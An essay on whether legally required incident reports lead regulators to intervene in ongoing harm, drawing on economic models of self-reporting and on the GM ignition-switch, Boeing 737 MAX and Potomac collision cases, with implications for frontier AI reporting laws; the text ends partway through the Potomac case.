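# Does mandatory incident reporting lead to intervention in ongoing harm? The evidence and its meaning for frontier AI

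## What a mandatory report is meant to set in motion

Mandatory incident reporting is a legal duty to tell an authority, such as a regulator, police force or emergency office, about defined events within a set time. Such duties are common in dangerous industries. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) gives American examples: hospitals report severe incidents to state agencies, airlines report certain accidents and collisions to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and makers of medical devices report malfunctions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Legislators have recently extended such duties to artificial intelligence in the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

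The usual argument for mandatory reporting is that an authority that knows of a danger will act on it. But a duty to report only ensures that the authority is told. A company can file every report on time, and the agency can log them all, while the faulty product stays on sale and nobody breaks the reporting law. For the people using the product, the important measure is how often the authority intervenes while it can still stop the harm.

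Intervention means an act that stops or limits harm, such as a recall, a suspension, the removal of a dangerous person or a shutdown order. Opening a file or questioning the company does not count, though both may be necessary first. Harm is ongoing if it is continuing, or likely to recur from the same source, when the report arrives. A plane crash is over before anyone reports it, but if the cause was a part that 200 other aircraft also carry, the harm counts as ongoing. Official forms can leave it unclear whether harm has ended. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that the European Commission's reporting template asks for an incident's "end date" without defining it, so a company could enter the day it fixed the system or the day people stopped suffering from the fault.

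### From event to intervention

Eight steps lie between the event and the end of the harm.

1. Someone detects the event. Automated monitoring misses a good deal: Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative-AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.
2. The organisation judges the event reportable. It compares what happened with the reporting threshold, the conditions an event must meet before the duty applies. Some American states exempted breaches of encrypted data from their notification laws, and companies then kept quiet about breaches in which the thief had taken the encryption key as well, according to work by Kesari that Wei and Heim summarise.
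3. The organisation sends the report. Many do not, even under a legal duty. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, point to evidence of low compliance with mandatory reporting of adverse vaccine reactions.
4. The overseeing body receives the report and sorts it. This is triage: deciding which reports to investigate, and in what order. *Error Reporting Systems*, a chapter of the Institute of Medicine's 2000 report on medical error, gives a sense of the volumes. Connecticut received almost 15,000 reports in 1996, and 14,000 of them came from nursing homes, so anyone looking for a serious hospital error had to get past those first.
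5. The body investigates. The same chapter drew on interviews with 13 American states, several of which complained that hospitals' reports were inadequate and variable. Many lacked the money to analyse them anyway.
6. The body decides whether to intervene. An official has to choose between acting on incomplete evidence and waiting for more, and either choice can turn out to be an expensive mistake.
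7. The body acts. It needs the legal means as well as the will. Stop power is the authority to order an activity halted before a full investigation or trial; a body without it has to persuade the company or go to court.
8. The harm ends. It may not, if the order covers the wrong product, arrives late or goes unheeded.

The chain fails if any step fails, so even tolerable failure rates compound. If each of the eight steps succeeded 90% of the time, independently of the others, the harm would end in about 43% of cases (0.9⁸). This figure is only an illustration, because real steps are not independent. An agency short of staff, for example, will probably sort, investigate and decide badly all at once. A single weak step also limits the whole chain. If the agency decides to intervene in only 10% of the cases that call for it, no improvement in detection or reporting can raise the share of cases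 in which the harm ends above 10%.

Reporting duties mainly govern the organisation, which judges the event and sends the report. The overseeing body can often decide for itself what to do next. In some of the states that the Institute of Medicine interviewed, a report alerted the health department, which considered whether to inspect. After an inspection, the department might demand a correction or leave a notice on file for the next licence review. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) similarly observes that the EU AI Act explicitly tasks authorities with responsive measures such as a recall only where the incident involves a high-risk system. Many reports call for no action, so discretion is not in itself a defect. But it allows the outcome that Macrae (2016) describes in patient safety, where major disasters revealed widespread failures to understand and respond to incidents already reported.

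### Stopping, learning, deterring, informing

Legislators require incident reports for several reasons, and intervention is only one of them. A report can help an authority stop ongoing harm and help an industry learn how to prevent similar harm. The prospect of having to file a report, and of the consequences that may follow, can deter carelessness. If the authority publishes the reports it receives, the public can learn which products or places to avoid.

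The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), which explains the reporting duty for high-risk AI systems, lists four objectives similar to these: early warning of harmful patterns, accountability of providers, timely corrective measures, and transparency. Other writers mostly name two, learning and accountability, so "accountability" has to include deterrence, punishment and any action to stop ongoing harm. Bommasani and colleagues describe the goal of adverse event reporting as collecting information that may help warn users, inform later regulation or develop best practice. They discuss stopping ongoing harm largely in terms of powers that other agencies already hold. Sidhu and colleagues list the purpose of AI incident reports as an open problem.

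These purposes call for different reporting systems. Learning works best with many candid reports, including reports of near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not. Reason (2000), in *Human error*, argued that without detailed analysis of mishaps, near misses and "free lessons" nobody can uncover recurrent error traps. Near misses also make up most of the incidents there are to learn from. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. An official whose job is to stop harm has to set aside most of these harmless incidents, although a near miss is sometimes the only warning of a fault that will soon injure someone. The European Commission defends its restriction of reporting to serious incidents on the grounds that authorities could otherwise receive a flow of reports that require no action.

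People are also less candid when a report can lead to a penalty or press coverage. Wei and Heim find that few reporting systems in practice pursue both learning and accountability. They explain that people will not volunteer their mistakes to an agency that may fine them.

A reporting system can help a regulator learn from harm without stopping it, as an invented case shows. Suppose a country requires building owners to report every injury from a closing lift door. One maker's door sensor, fitted in 3,000 lifts, fails in cold weather. Over one winter the owners report 40 injuries, all on time. In spring the regulator's engineers trace the fault to the sensor and publish a bulletin that regulators abroad adopt, and no lift built afterwards has the defect. But the pattern was clear by the ninth report, in December, when the regulator could have taken the lifts out of service. Because it didn't,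 the doors injured another 31 people. If it had shut all 3,000 lifts in December and never found out why the doors had closed, it would have prevented those injuries but not learned how to keep the fault out of new lifts.

The same case shows why an action rate, the share of reports followed by intervention, means little unless we know which reports it counts and over what period. For the winter the rate is 0 out of 40, since a bulletin is not an intervention. If the regulator orders owners the following year to replace every old sensor, the two-year rate becomes 40 out of 40, even though the same 31 people were hurt. Had the regulator acted at once on all 40 reports but also received 960 reports of one-off accidents with nothing left to stop, its action rate would have been only 4%, though nobody would have been at fault for the low rate. The most informative rate counts only reports of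 ongoing harm, and only interventions that came in time to limit it.

Aviation has a reporting system that can identify a hazard but cannot force anyone to fix it. The Aviation Safety Reporting System takes confidential reports of hazards from pilots and others in the industry. NASA runs it because pilots were reluctant to report incidents to the FAA, which regulates them. Wei and Heim call it the gold standard of voluntary reporting. It has no enforcement powers, and it does not advocate particular solutions because its managers believe that doing so would compromise its standing as an honest broker. *Error Reporting Systems* describes how it had warned the FAA and the airlines about problems with aircraft call signs throughout its 23-year history, yet no agency had found a permanent solution. Its managers kept issuing the alerts to remind people that the problem remained unsolved. The system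 was still working as intended, because its designers had given up the power to compel action in exchange for candid reports, which it received.

Deterrence, unlike the other purposes, can reduce harm without any intervention. According to Wei and Heim's summary, Kesari found that laws requiring companies to report cybersecurity incidents to state attorneys general cut consumer complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average, possibly because firms became more careful. A reporting duty might therefore be worth having even if the overseeing body hardly ever acted on a report. But deterrence offers little to someone whom a particular product is harming now. Publication has a similar limit, and Bommasani and colleagues concede that transparency alone will not put right a harm that has occurred.

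### Mandatory reports, voluntary reports, complaints and tips

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) sorts reports to outside bodies by who sends them and why. In mandatory reporting, organisations must report certain incidents, usually to a government agency. In voluntary reporting, the reporting system's operators encourage individuals and groups to report. Citizen reporting is similar, but the reports come from the public, journalists and watchdog organisations. The paper sets aside customers' complaints to a company about its products, because these do not go to an independent body. A tip is a further kind of report, in which somebody, often an insider, tells an authority about another party's conduct.

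These differences affect intervention because each sender knows different things. A mandatory report normally comes from the party that controls the source of the harm. That party has the technical detail and the means to fix the fault, but also the most to lose from an accurate description. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that every AI reporting duty it examined requires a single actor to report on what it controls. None requires anyone to combine reports across providers, so a pattern across several companies could be missed. People who complain know that the harm is real and ongoing, but they seldom know its cause, and they mostly tell the wrong party to get it stopped. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, consumers with a product problem told the retailer or service provider 81% of the time, the manufacturer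 26% of the time and a government agency 10% of the time.

People have long disagreed about whether making reporting mandatory produces better reports. *Why error reporting systems should be voluntary* (Cohen, 2000) argues that voluntary systems give better information for reducing errors. The Institute of Medicine's committee wanted both kinds of system, run separately, with the mandatory one limited to deaths and serious harm. It also noted that some experts consider all reporting effectively voluntary, because people can evade a mandate. In AI, voluntary initiatives still do most of the reporting, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026). Much of it goes to public databases whose editors have no power to intervene.

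### More reports, or more intervention

Evidence that a reporting duty produces more reports is not evidence that those reports produce more intervention, though discussions of reporting laws often conflate the two claims. Colorado's hospital programme received 17 reports in its first two years and more than 1,000 ten years later, according to *Error Reporting Systems*. That increase does not show whether the state's health department stopped anything it would otherwise have missed. *Error Reporting Systems* states bluntly that the volume of reports does not indicate success. It gives the example of concentrated potassium chloride, a drug kept on hospital wards, which continued to kill patients while several public and private systems were closely monitoring medication errors.

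*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which scores countries on their AI rules, has separate criteria for whether a country imposes a reporting duty and whether AI incidents there have drawn an official response or action. A country can meet either without the other. A public statement would presumably satisfy the second criterion, even if no one intervened to stop the harm.

Each kind of available evidence covers a different part of the problem. Formal models can show that extra reports could lead to less action, and under what assumptions, but not how often this happens. Official inquiries can follow a single case through all eight steps, often with documents that nobody else could have obtained. However, governments call them after something has gone badly wrong, so they are a poor guide to how often reports fail. Agency statistics come closest to an action rate if the agency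 counts recalls and suspensions separately from letters and closed files, though they rarely show whether the agency would have acted without the report. Comparisons of places or periods with and without a reporting duty are the best way to find out what the duty caused, but researchers can often measure only the number of reports or the amount of harm, not intervention. The record of AI systems is the most directly relevant to the new laws, but it is also the shortest, and much of it comes from the companies themselves.

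## Formal models of when more reports bring more action, and when less

### The arithmetic of triage

An overseeing body that can investigate only some of its reports may stop less harm when it receives more of them. Suppose an agency receives 10,000 reports in a year, and 100 of them concern serious ongoing harm. Its staff skim every report and flag those that look serious. They flag 90% of the serious cases and 10% of the rest, which gives 90 correct flags and 990 wrong ones, so 8.3% of the 1,080 flagged reports concern serious harm. If the agency has the staff to investigate 200 reports and picks them at random from those flagged, it finds about 17 of the 100 serious cases.

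Legislators then lower the reporting threshold. The agency now receives 20,000 reports, including 110 real cases, 10 more than before. Staff screen as accurately as they did before and flag 99 real cases and 1,989 others, so only 4.7% of the flagged reports are real. With the same 200 investigations, the agency finds about 9 real cases, roughly half as many as before, even though more were reported.

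The percentages come from Bayes' rule, which gives the probability that a flagged report is real:

P(real | flagged) = t × b / (t × b + f × (1 − b))

Here b is the base rate, the share of all reports that are real cases; t is the share of real cases that staff flag; and f is the share of other reports that they flag by mistake. In the first year, the share of flags that are real cases is 0.9 × 0.01 / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99), or 8.3%. The new threshold changed only b, which fell from 1% to 0.55%. When real cases are this rare, most flags are mistakes, and halving the base rate nearly halves the share of flags that are real.

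The number of real cases the agency finds is the number of investigations multiplied by the probability that an investigated report is a real case. If the agency cannot investigate more reports or screen them better, extra reports help only when they contain a higher share of real cases than the reports it already gets. Ending an exemption, such as the one for breaches of encrypted data, could raise that share by bringing in serious cases. But lowering the reporting threshold usually brings in milder events.

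Better screening or more investigators would reverse the loss:

| | Reports | Real cases | Flagged | Share of flagged that are real | Investigated | Real cases found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold | 10,000 | 100 | 1,080 | 8.3% | 200 | 17 |
| Lower threshold | 20,000 | 110 | 2,088 | 4.7% | 200 | 9 |
| Lower threshold, wrong flags cut to 5% | 20,000 | 110 | 1,094 | 9.1% | 200 | 18 |
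| Lower threshold, twice the investigators | 20,000 | 110 | 2,088 | 4.7% | 400 | 19 |

An agency that could investigate every flagged report would also gain from the lower threshold, but it would find only 9 more cases from 1,008 more investigations. The example assumes that investigators choose flagged reports at random, which is pessimistic because they normally have some idea which are worst. Ranking the reports is another round of screening and improves the result in the same way. An agency may also find a case without stopping the harm, so 17 and 9 are upper limits on the number of interventions.

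### Why a bank may report everything

In the example, legislators caused the flood of reports by changing the threshold. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, showed that reporters can cause one themselves if the penalty for not reporting is high enough. He studied money laundering, where American banks must report any activity they consider suspicious. The rules are deliberately vague about what counts as suspicious, so that launderers cannot learn exactly what to avoid.

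The model has two players, a bank and the government, and a single money transfer that is either legitimate or laundering. The bank decides whether to pay to monitor the transfer. If it does, it gets a signal that the transfer looks suspicious or innocent, and the signal is usually right. The bank then decides whether to file a report, which also costs something. The government sees whether the bank filed, but not the bank's signal, and then decides how hard to investigate. If the government successfully prosecutes laundering that the bank did not report, it fines the bank. It never fines a bank for reporting a legitimate transfer.

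The bank's trouble is that an innocent-looking transfer may still be laundering. Let q be the probability that it is, I the probability that the government uncovers laundering that nobody reported, F the fine and c the cost of filing a report. The bank will report even innocent-looking transfers once

F × I × q > c

Suppose, as in the triage example, that 1% of transfers are laundering and the signal is right 90% of the time. Then q is about 0.11%. If a report costs $100 and the government uncovers 1% of unreported laundering, the bank starts reporting everything when the fine passes about $8.9 million. These dollar figures are invented, but real fines can be large. AmSouth Bank paid $50 million for failing to file reports. A fine can also be too small. If monitoring costs another $100 per transfer, the bank will not monitor unless the fine is at least about $1.2 million.

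Between those two limits, the bank reports only transfers that look suspicious, and 8.3% of those it reports are laundering. Above the upper limit it reports every transfer, and the share drops to 1%, the same as among all transfers. The published version of the paper, Takáts (2011), describes this effect as "more reports can mean less information". The government is then as likely to prosecute laundering as if the bank had sent no reports, but society is worse off because the bank has paid for monitoring and paperwork that did not help identify laundering. As fines rise, the expected number of prosecutions therefore first rises and later falls back to where it began.

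Takáts derives his remedies from the same inequality. The government can lower the fine, F, or promise banks that report well a period without fines. It can also raise the cost of filing, c, by charging a fee for each report. He argues that every report dilutes the value of all the others, and that the bank doesn't bear this loss without a fee. He adds that the government could return the fees to the industry as a whole without weakening each bank's incentive to file fewer reports. With the probabilities used above, a fee becomes necessary when monitoring costs more than about eight times as much as filing, because any fine high enough to make the bank monitor would then also make it report everything. Technology that makes filing cheaper has the opposite effect of a fee and can cause this problem.

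He also concludes, less intuitively, that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful. Greater harm justifies more investigation, which raises I, and the bank responds to the product of F and I. A legislature that also raises the fine in response to a crisis may push banks past the limit.

Takáts's evidence for this is suggestive at best. American fines and restitution rose six-fold between 1996 and 2001, and banks filed far more reports, yet money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. He cites estimates that the volume of laundering was roughly constant. But prosecutions can fall for many reasons, and he concedes that the evidence is scattered.

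*The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared changes in reporting at Italian banks that the authorities had inspected with changes at other banks. Inspected banks filed more reports afterward, especially where the authority had followed the inspection with some kind of intervention, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. This counts against the idea that pressure on reporters produces nothing else. It is still consistent with Takáts's model, in which pressure improves reporting up to a point, because Italian banks may not have reached that point. The finding also does not show that anyone acted on the additional reports. More recently, dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022) called excessive reporting a crucial shortcoming that any anti-money-laundering system has to address.

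The extreme result, in which reports become worthless, depends on the assumption that the government learns nothing from a report except that it exists. In practice, reports to the American authorities run to three pages, and someone who reads them can tell a strong suspicion from a precautionary filing. But reading takes staff time, and an agency without enough of it still has to choose which reports to read.

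### Reporting one's own violations

Most safety laws require an organisation to report on itself, unlike a bank, which reports on its customers and has to guess what they are doing. Kaplow and Shavell (1994) analyse self-reporting in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, and in their model high penalties for failing to report do no damage.

They start from an authority that examines people at random. Each person faces an examination with probability p, and anyone who turns out to have done harm pays a sanction s. A violator who keeps quiet can therefore expect to pay p × s on average. The authority then offers a smaller sanction, r, to violators who come forward, and does not examine them. They will report if and only if

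r ≤ p × s

If violators face a 10% chance of examination and a $1 million sanction, they come forward as long as confessing costs them no more than $100,000. If the authority sets r, the sanction for confessing, at exactly $100,000, breaking the rule costs the same on average as before, so the same people break it. But the authority saves money because it has fewer people to examine. If 200 out of 1,000 firms break a rule and all 200 confess, it needs 80 examinations rather than 100 to keep the chance of examination at 10% for the rest.

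Every report in this model is true, since an innocent firm has no reason to confess and pay r. Kaplow and Shavell therefore favour the highest feasible sanction for silence. Their conclusion differs from Takáts's because of what the reporter knows and what a report costs. Their violator knows what it has done, and the payment r discourages needless reports much as Takáts's fee would. Takáts's bank is unsure, and a report takes a compliance officer between half an hour and three hours. A safety law that heavily penalises silence, makes reporting nearly free and covers events that are hard to classify gives organisations the bank's incentives, even though they are reporting on themselves.

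The savings can disappear once processing costs enter the calculation. Kaplow and Shavell show that self-reporting then saves money only if

p × (cost of an examination) > (1 − p) × (cost of processing a report and collecting the payment)

If the authority examines 10% of firms at $5,000 each, confessions save it money only if each one costs less than about $556 to process. That limit falls as the share of firms examined falls, so an authority that seldom inspects will find it hard to meet. Confessions may also save nothing where officers watch for violations, as traffic police do, since a few confessions would hardly reduce the number of officers needed on the road.

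All this concerns the cost of enforcement. In the model, the harm is over before the violator reports it, and the report leads to a payment rather than an intervention. Kaplow and Shavell mention only in a footnote that early notice of a toxic spill may make it easier to limit the damage.

### Reports that bring earlier repair

Innes (1999), in *Remediation and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement*, models that possibility for violations whose effects can still be cleaned up. In the model, firms that report always clean up to the efficient extent, while firms that don't report clean up only if the authority catches them. Reporting is therefore valuable even if it deters nobody and saves nothing on inspections.

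The argument is easy to set out in notation that is not Innes's own. Let cleaning up cost K and prevent further harm worth B, with B larger than K, and let p be the chance that the authority catches a firm that has kept quiet. Each report then brings an expected gain of

(1 − p) × (B − K)

because clean-up would have happened anyway with probability p. Take a chemical leak that costs $2 million to clean up and will otherwise do $10 million of further damage. If the authority catches 20% of silent firms, a report is worth 0.8 × $8 million, or $6.4 million. The gain is largest where the authority would have been least likely to find the leak for itself.

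The firm sees the matter differently, because a report now brings it a clean-up bill. It will come forward only if

r + K ≤ p × (s + K)

In the example, even if the authority does not fine firms that report, the penalty for not reporting has to be at least $8 million on top of the clean-up. Innes finds that the government can raise this penalty at no cost, because firms that report do not pay it, and can then get the same deterrence with less inspection.

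The inequality also applies when an authority answers reports with recalls or shutdown orders, with K as the cost of the recall or the lost business. The more reliably the authority intervenes, the more a report costs the organisation, so the penalty for silence or the chance of detection must be larger to keep it reporting. A regulator that acts on reports more often but changes nothing else should expect some organisations to stop sending them.

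Delay also reduces B. If the leak does its damage over ten weeks, a report in the ninth week prevents very little. ESMT Berlin's *How to make firms disclose environmental violations* (2018) describes a model by Peng Sun that deals with timing. In the model, a firm that discloses a hazard caused by a random event, such as an equipment failure, gets a reward that shrinks between one inspection and the next, so a firm that waits loses money. The reward can be a reduced penalty, and the firm still has to clean up.

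In Innes's model the firm carries out the repair, so the overseeing body never has to decide whether to act. The model therefore fits well where the law requires firms to both report and fix a problem, but less well where the harm continues until an official orders an end to it.

### Enforcement, knowledge and the power to act

If organisations believe that nobody will look, p is close to zero and hardly any report is worth filing. Kaplow and Shavell observe that the discount for reporting is often modest in practice even where detection is far from certain, so the incentive is already weak. Poor inspections weaken it further. If an inspection misses a share e of the violations it looks for, the condition for reporting becomes r ≤ p × (1 − e) × s. Inspecting every firm but missing 70% of violations therefore gives firms no more reason to report than inspecting 30% of firms and missing none.

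Stafford's *Self-policing in a Targeted Enforcement Regime* models regulators who promise gentler future treatment to firms that police themselves. This leniency can make up for weak enforcement by leading firms to look harder for accidental violations and to disclose and repair more of them. Under reasonable conditions, however, self-policing can replace deliberate compliance, so firms put less effort into avoiding violations.

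Kaplow and Shavell assume that violators know what they did, but concede that a firm may not realise that a chemical it uses is a regulated toxic substance. Firms may also prefer not to find out. *Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) examines the complaint that firms audit themselves too little because they fear that others will use the findings against them. A regulator then has to give firms a reason to look for problems as well as to fix them. Raising the penalty for a known but unreported violation does not obviously help, since a firm that never looked does not know of any violation to report.

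The US Environmental Protection Agency has tried to supply the missing incentive. Since 1995, its audit policy has offered to reduce the part of a fine that reflects a violation's gravity if the firm finds, discloses and corrects the violation itself. According to *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), the violations firms reported under the policy were typically minor. Firms may have disclosed the cheap violations and withheld the expensive ones, as the inequality with K predicts, or their audits may have found few serious ones. In either case, few of the reports would have helped an official find serious ongoing harm.

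The models are weakest on whether the agency can and will act. In Takáts's model, the government chooses the investigative effort that does the most good, which is proportional to the share of the harm that a prosecution can still prevent. If that share falls by 90%, so does the effort. An agency without stop power is in roughly this position. It may reasonably ignore a true report because investigating would achieve little, and changing the reporting rules would not alter that. None of these models includes an agency that receives a true report, could stop the harm and fails to do so. Explaining such failures requires evidence about how organisations work.

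### A few reporters with complex reports

Only a handful of companies count as frontier developers, the firms that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Rablen and Samuel (2021), in *Self-reporting and Market Structure*, point out that earlier models of self-reporting, including those of Kaplow and Shavell and of Innes, assume many small firms. Their own model, which is not about AI, has a few large firms that compete in the same market and can pay to make harm less likely. The rule for when a firm reports stays the same, and self-reporting still makes society better off overall. But firms may take more care or less, depending on how concentrated the market is and on whether the cost of an audit grows with the size of the firm. The earlier result that self-reporting leaves behaviour unchanged therefore may not hold in an industry with few firms. A regulator who could also set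 the number of firms would accept more harm in exchange for more competition.

An office that receives 60 reports a year can read them all, so it doesn't need to pick at random. But it may not have time to investigate them all. If a specialist needs six weeks to understand one AI incident, 60 reports require 360 weeks of work, and four specialists who each work 45 weeks a year can supply only 180. (These figures are also invented.) The office would have to leave half the reports uninvestigated, even though a banking regulator would consider 60 a trivial number. A lower reporting threshold could then still crowd out serious cases by taking up specialists' time.

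Takáts's assumption that a report conveys only a yes or a no mostly fails for frontier AI. A developer can describe what its system did, hand over logs and answer questions, and an office that deals with only a few companies can ask for all of this. Precautionary reports then do less damage, provided that the office employs people who can judge the answers. Without them, the office learns little from a 50-page technical report beyond the fact that the company filed it. The office also cannot learn from experience, as a banking regulator can, how often reported events turn out to be serious, because a dozen reports of a new kind of event provide very little evidence about that rate.

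Since developers would mostly be reporting on their own systems, Kaplow and Shavell's model seems a better fit than Takáts's, but its assumption about knowledge is doubtful because a developer may not know what its system did, or may learn of it from an outsider. Pfaff and Sanchirico's problem applies fully if the law penalises only the incidents that a company knew about. When a report concerns a customer's misuse of a model, the developer is much more like the bank in Takáts's model. It has to judge somebody else's intentions, and it has a strong incentive to report too much if only silence is penalised.

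Enforcement could in principle be more credible than in most industries, since an authority can examine five companies every year but could never examine 5,000. That makes p high, but the examinations may still be inaccurate, and an inspector who misses most faults in a complex system gives the developer little reason to report them. Innes's inequality is also hard to satisfy when the remedy is to withdraw a major product. If withdrawal would cost a developer $500 million and the authority would discover the fault half the time, the penalty for silence has to be at least $500 million on top of the cost of withdrawal, even if the report itself costs nothing. A statute that caps fines well below that figure relies on other incentives, such as reputation, employees who would speak out, or the developer's own wish to stop the harm.

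## Inquiries into transport and vehicle safety

American transport regulators have several times failed to act on true reports when they could have, a kind of failure that the formal models leave out. Because people died, auditors, legislators and accident investigators later examined the agencies' files and established who had known what, and when.

### The General Motors ignition switch

In several small General Motors (GM) cars, the ignition key turned too easily. If the driver's knee knocked the key ring, the switch could slip from "run" to "accessory". The engine then stalled, the power steering and power brakes stopped working, and the air bags might not inflate in a crash. From February 2014 GM recalled 8.7 million vehicles in the United States over the fault. By June 2015 its compensation fund had accepted claims for 114 deaths and 229 injuries.

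The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate vehicle defects and require recalls. It had held evidence of the switch fault since 2003, according to the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015). Some of that evidence came from mandatory reports. A 2000 law requires manufacturers to send NHTSA "early warning" data every quarter, including every claim of death or injury. Between 2003 and 2013, GM sent about 2,000 death and injury reports on the models it later recalled, about 90 of which involved at least one death. It also sent about 15,600 field reports, each describing a problem with a particular vehicle. Owners voluntarily submitted 9,266 complaints. These totals cover all problems with those models, so only some of the reports concerned the switch.

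Some complaints to NHTSA described GM's ignition switch defect exactly. In September 2003 the owner of a Saturn Ion reported that the engine had cut out three times when a knee touched the keys, twice at 65 miles an hour. NHTSA's contractors filed the complaint under headlight switches. GM's mandatory reports were no easier to connect, because GM filed them under different categories. It put one employee's account of knocking the key holder under "Engine and Engine Cooling", another's under "Electrical", and a service bulletin on the problem under "Steering". The regulations provided 24 codes for a vehicle that may have 15,000 components, and NHTSA let each manufacturer decide how to use the codes.

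In February 2007, after a fatal crash in a Chevrolet Cobalt, a Wisconsin state trooper connected engine stalls, which had looked like a nuisance, with the air bags. The trooper had searched NHTSA's website and found five complaints about Cobalt switches turning off on the road. GM passed the trooper's report to NHTSA that June, and the two employees who reviewed it did not note the connection. Crash investigators working for another part of NHTSA had suggested the same cause in April, but the defects office told the auditors that its staff never reviewed the crash investigators' findings. The service bulletin had also been in NHTSA's database since February, yet the agency's investigators told a House committee that they did not know of it until after the recall, according to HeraldNet's *House panel*.

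In September 2007 a NHTSA screener proposed an investigation into air bags that had failed to inflate in Cobalts and Ions, and linked the problem to 29 crashes and four deaths. A panel rejected the proposal in November and recorded no reason. Staff later told the Office of Inspector General that the panel had blamed unbelted drivers and cars that left the road. NHTSA's air-bag investigator had also argued that owners complained about these cars no more often than about similar ones. A senior official who had missed the meeting wrote that the proposal "looks like one we want to jump on". Managers told the screener to keep monitoring the problem, but the screener left in 2008 and nobody took over. Another screener looked again in 2010 and dropped it because the complaint rate had fallen. In 2012 and 2013 GM sent 13 field reports that may have concerned the ignition switch, and NHTSA's staff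 read only one. GM had started using a newer Word format that NHTSA's screening software could not open.

GM itself announced the recall on 7 February 2014, nearly 11 years after the first complaint and more than six years after the panel's decision. NHTSA had never opened an investigation.

Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee concluded that NHTSA should have found the defect seven years before the recall, as PBS's *Safety agency mishandled GM recall, House panel says* (2014) reported. Two senior Democrats objected that the Republicans had almost ignored GM, which "knew much, much more", according to Fleet Management Weekly's *House Dems Defend NHTSA*. GM paid a $35 million penalty in 2014 for reporting the defect to NHTSA too late. The inspector general's auditors did not examine whether GM had disclosed everything it should have. Their evidence therefore shows that NHTSA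 overlooked information it already had, but not how much sooner it would have acted on a full and honest report.

NHTSA's staff made little use of the mandatory data and relied mainly on complaints, partly because the early-warning data could be months old by the time they saw it. NHTSA had the authority to inspect manufacturers' records but had never used it, and the head of the defects office told the auditors that it relied on the "honor system". One manufacturer left out about 1,700 death and injury claims and reported the omission itself in 2014. In Kaplow and Shavell's terms, the chance of detection was close to zero. Reform was slow. In a follow-up audit, the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General (2016) found that NHTSA had written a training plan for its defect investigators but had not carried it out.

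### The 737 MAX between two crashes

NHTSA never understood the defect in GM's cars, but the FAA understood the danger of the Boeing 737 MAX well enough to quantify it.

On 29 October 2018 a 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. International aviation rules oblige governments to notify one another of such accidents, so the FAA, which had certified the 737 MAX, learned of the crash immediately. FlightGlobal reported that on 7 November the FAA issued an airworthiness directive, a binding order to operators. The directive cautioned pilots to review what to do if the nose dropped without their command. It did not mention MCAS, according to Aerospace America, and other 737 MAXs kept flying with the same software.

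FAA staff then estimated that if the software was not changed, the fleet would have 15.4 crashes over its life, killing 2,921 people (The Columbian, *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*). They finished the analysis on 3 December, but the FAA did not ground the aircraft. On 10 March 2019, 97 days later, a second 737 MAX crashed, in Ethiopia, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the type three days later, after many other countries had done so.

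When a House committee published the analysis in December 2019, the FAA said it had used the document to validate its earlier directive, according to Roll Call's *FAA review predicted fatalities after first Boeing 737 Max crash* (2019). The agency's head said that "immediate aggressive action was being taken". The House Transportation Committee was unpersuaded and titled its account of the analysis "Gambling with the Public's Safety" in its final report on the aircraft.

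A rough calculation, not the FAA's own, suggests how officials could have seen the estimate and waited. Over a service life of 30 years or more, 15.4 crashes average at most about one every two years. If Boeing needed five months to replace the software, the chance of another crash before then would be about one in five. It would be lower early on, when Boeing had delivered only a few hundred of the thousands of aircraft it expected to sell. An official might have found that tolerable beside the certain cost of grounding the fleet. But the risk was enormous by aviation standards. The FAA told Congress in *Status of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2019) that American commercial airlines had suffered one passenger death in more than 90 million flights over ten years.

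The FAA also relied on pilots to contain the danger. AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019) reported that the agency expected 99 out of 100 crews to follow the directive and react successfully within 10 seconds. The forecast therefore depended on a judgement about how people behave when several alarms go off at once. An independent review that Congress later required criticised the FAA's method, in part, according to The Columbian, for using subjective judgements in place of data.

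The November directive would also be hard to classify in a count of agency actions. It was a binding order issued nine days after the crash, so a statistician might well record it as a prompt intervention. But it left the source of the danger in place and relied on pilots to compensate for it. Anyone who computes an action rate has to decide whether such an order counts, and here that decision determines whether the FAA is recorded as acting within nine days or only after a second crash.

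### Close calls over the Potomac

On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter collided with an American Airlines regional jet approaching Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. The helicopter was following Route 4, a charted path along the Potomac River that crossed the approach to the airport's runway 33. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents but can only recommend changes. According to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), a helicopter flying over the eastern shore at the route's maximum altitude of 200 feet would pass about 75 feet below an airliner on a normal descent. The gap was smaller farther from the shore.

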